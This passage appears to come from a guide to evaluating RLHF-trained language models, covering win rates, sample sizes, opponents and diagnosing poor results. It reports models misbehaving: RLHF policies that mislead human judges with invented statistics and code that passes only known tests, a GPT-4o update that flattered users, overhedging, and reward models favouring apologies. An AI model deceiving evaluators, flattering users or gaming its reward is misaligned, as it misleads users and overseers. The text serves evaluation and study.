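| 4,000 | 2.5 | 55 | 540 words | 51% |

Up to step 1,000, the reward and the win rate rise together. By step 4,000, the reward is at its highest, but people no longer prefer the answers. Each win rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the drop from 66% to 63% could be chance, but the drop to 51% could not. Answer length is a possible cause to check first.

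The team should release the version from step 1,000, or one near it, and measure that version again on new prompts, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

Plotting the win rate against KL as well as against steps makes it easier to compare runs that used the same algorithm at different speeds. The KL values need to be in the same unit, because some software logs KL per token and some per answer. For a 300-token answer, the two differ by a factor of 300.

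If the reward stays flat and KL stays near zero, the policy has barely changed, and people's ratings can only confirm that. If KL climbs while the reward stays flat, the policy is changing without learning to score higher with the reward model, which points to noise in the scores or a bug.

### The right opponent

Comparing the final model with the same team's SFT model tests a claim that RLHF improved the model. Both should use the same base model, instructions and sampling settings. The prompts should come from users whose requests the team never used at any stage of training. The judges should be people who labelled none of the training data, because the reward model learned the preferences of those who did. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

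InstructGPT shows how much the opponent matters. These are win rates for the 175-billion-parameter version, from Ouyang and colleagues:

| Opponent, all with 175 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt containing examples | 71 ± 4% |
| The team's own SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |

The 85% includes everything that the demonstrations taught. It is a fair answer to a customer who asks whether to switch from GPT-3, and a bad answer to the question of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added. For that the figure is 73.4%, which is still a large effect. In odds, 85% is about 5.7 to 1 and 73.4% about 2.8 to 1. A good prompt, with no training at all, also closed much of GPT-3's gap. (The second and third rows are too close to rank those two opponents.)

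OpenAI met most of the conditions above. It tested on prompts from held-out customers, and its held-out annotators' preferences were similar to those of the training annotators.

Even the SFT comparison doesn't account for the extra resources RLHF uses. Training the SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, while training the final model took 60, plus the cost of tens of thousands of rankings. A stricter test would spend the same money on more demonstrations and compare the results. Few teams will do this, but it is worth considering for a team deciding whether to pay for RLHF a second time.

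A team that started from a released chat model and did no SFT of its own should compare its final model with that chat model. Comparing it with the base model would credit the team with the original developer's work.

### How many prompts?

If two models are equally good, the win rate on a finite set of prompts will still rarely be exactly 50%. Suppose a team wants to detect a true difference of δ from 50%, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists (the test's power). It needs about

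n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ²

prompts, with one judgement on each. The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. (That the product is also 1.96 is a coincidence.) For a win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and n is about 780. For 60% it is about 195, and for 52% about 4,900.

Having more people judge the same answers is a poor substitute for more prompts. Suppose a team has ten annotators each judge the same 78 pairs, for 780 judgements. If they agree as often as InstructGPT's annotators did, the correlation between two judgements of one pair is about 0.45, and the 780 are worth only

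780 / (1 + 9 × 0.45) ≈ 154

independent ones. Ties also use up prompts. If judges call a fifth of the pairs equal and the team leaves those out, it has to start with 975.

The 55% in the calculation is the win rate the annotators record. Random labelling errors pull this rate towards 50%, so with an error rate of 16%, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 1,700 prompts.

Teams often compare answers from before and after training on 100 prompts, find that the trained model wins 54% of the time, and report that it improved. The margin of error is ten points either way, so the model may have clearly improved or become somewhat worse.

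### What a win rate misses

People comparing answers to everyday requests won't notice a decline in abilities that those requests don't use. Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible end to a passage) and French-to-English translation. The pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective reduced all these declines, and the model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the others. Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

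Adding the pretraining text barely changed annotators' preferences, so a team that measured only win rates would have missed both the damage and the repair. Every evaluation should therefore run the same set of tests with known answers on the model before and after training.

Loss of variety is just as hard to see in a single pair of answers, because each answer may be fine by itself. A reader can test for it by asking the SFT model and the final model for a bedtime story 50 times each and counting the different plots. If the SFT model produces 30 and the final model 4, users who ask for a story every evening will notice, even though the final model may win most single comparisons.

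The results should include a separate column for answer length, and the win rate among pairs of answers of about equal length. If the final model wins 62% of comparisons overall but 51% at equal length, most of the apparent gain may come from longer answers.

To find false claims, someone has to check a sample of answers against sources, with no time limit. RLHF can reduce such claims. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information the user supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They also learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect the models hedge because they had told annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty.

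A team can test for flattery by sending each question twice, once from a user who believes the right answer and once from a user who believes a wrong one, and counting how often the model's answer changes with the user's belief. Annotators like answers that agree with them, so this test is necessary even when the win rate looks excellent.

### When training makes mistakes more convincing

Human judges are a weak point because training can make wrong answers harder for them to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading comprehension and programming tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two options and argued for it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which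 were which. The 35 people judging the reading answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten students judging the programs had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer as right, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
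|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that people found persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the students thought of and failed others. The students had spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

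In a control run, the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead. Accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem and the PPO software was working.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that their trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the inputs. The software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model received no passage at all. Neither model could usually identify the right option, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

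Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the cut passages explain why the model failed to learn, but perhaps not why accuracy fell in the original experiment. They reran only one of the three settings and used no human judges. They would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect in programming.

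Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies also cut long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is a reasonable basis for the design, but the paper should have stated it instead of presenting the setup as standard practice. The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training. It does undercut the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect by default, and the size of the effect in a sound pipeline is unknown. A company would be using a similar setup if it trained a model to answer questions about long contracts with a reward model that never reads the contracts.

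### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure of this kind in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

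The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

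By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the A/B test, real users comparing models on their own requests preferred the worse one. A blind comparison on unseen prompts could easily have given the same result, since flattery can please people in a single answer but serve them badly over weeks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

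Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It committed to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI published both statements within days of the withdrawal, so apart from the withdrawal itself, they mostly contain promises.

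### Finding the cause of a disappointing result

When people don't prefer the final model, the problem may be in the data, the reward model or the optimisation. Buying more comparisons helps with only some of these, so it is better to identify the cause first.

| What the team finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reward hardly rises, and KL stays near zero | Optimisation | A higher learning rate, a weaker KL penalty, or a reward model whose scores differ more |
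| The reward rises on training prompts but not on unseen ones | Too few or too similar prompts | More varied prompts, or a shorter run |
| People prefer an earlier version to the last one | Over-optimisation | Release the earlier version, then collect fresh comparisons |
| Two annotators agree about the new answers, and the reward model disagrees with them | Reward model | Comparisons between the new answers, or a larger reward model |
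| The annotators disagree with each other about the new answers | Unclear instructions, or answers that are too alike | Clearer instructions, and a sample of pairs to read |
| Annotators like the answers, but experts with more time find more errors | Labels from people who couldn't check | More time, tools or expertise for each comparison |

Before any of this, somebody should read twenty complete inputs exactly as the policy and the reward model receive them. That takes an hour and would have exposed the missing passages in Wen's experiment. It also helps to count how often the model answers A, how many answers hit the length limit, and how many begin with the same words. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which anyone reading the top-scored answers would soon notice.

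Repeating the best-of-n test on the SFT model's answers, with n = 16, helps show whether a problem comes from the reward model or the optimisation. If people prefer the reward model's picks but not the RL-trained policy's answers, the reward model is good enough for mild selection, and the team should look at the training run or how far it went. If people don't prefer the picks either, a better training algorithm won't help.

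Another test, suggested by Wen's control run, is to replace the reward with one the team knows is right, such as an answer key for a few thousand maths problems, and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy still doesn't improve, the training software is probably broken, or the problems are too easy or too hard for the model.

If the reward model seems to be the problem, its errors on the best answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows theoretically that a reward model which correctly ranks the top 10% or so of answers can support nearly the best possible win rate at moderate KL, even if it misjudges the rest. Training moves the policy towards the top-scored answers, so a team should collect its next comparisons among those, between good answers and slightly better ones.

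The team can check whether more comparisons of the same kind would help by training a reward model on half of the existing ones, repeating the best-of-n test with it, and seeing whether the answers it picks are worse.
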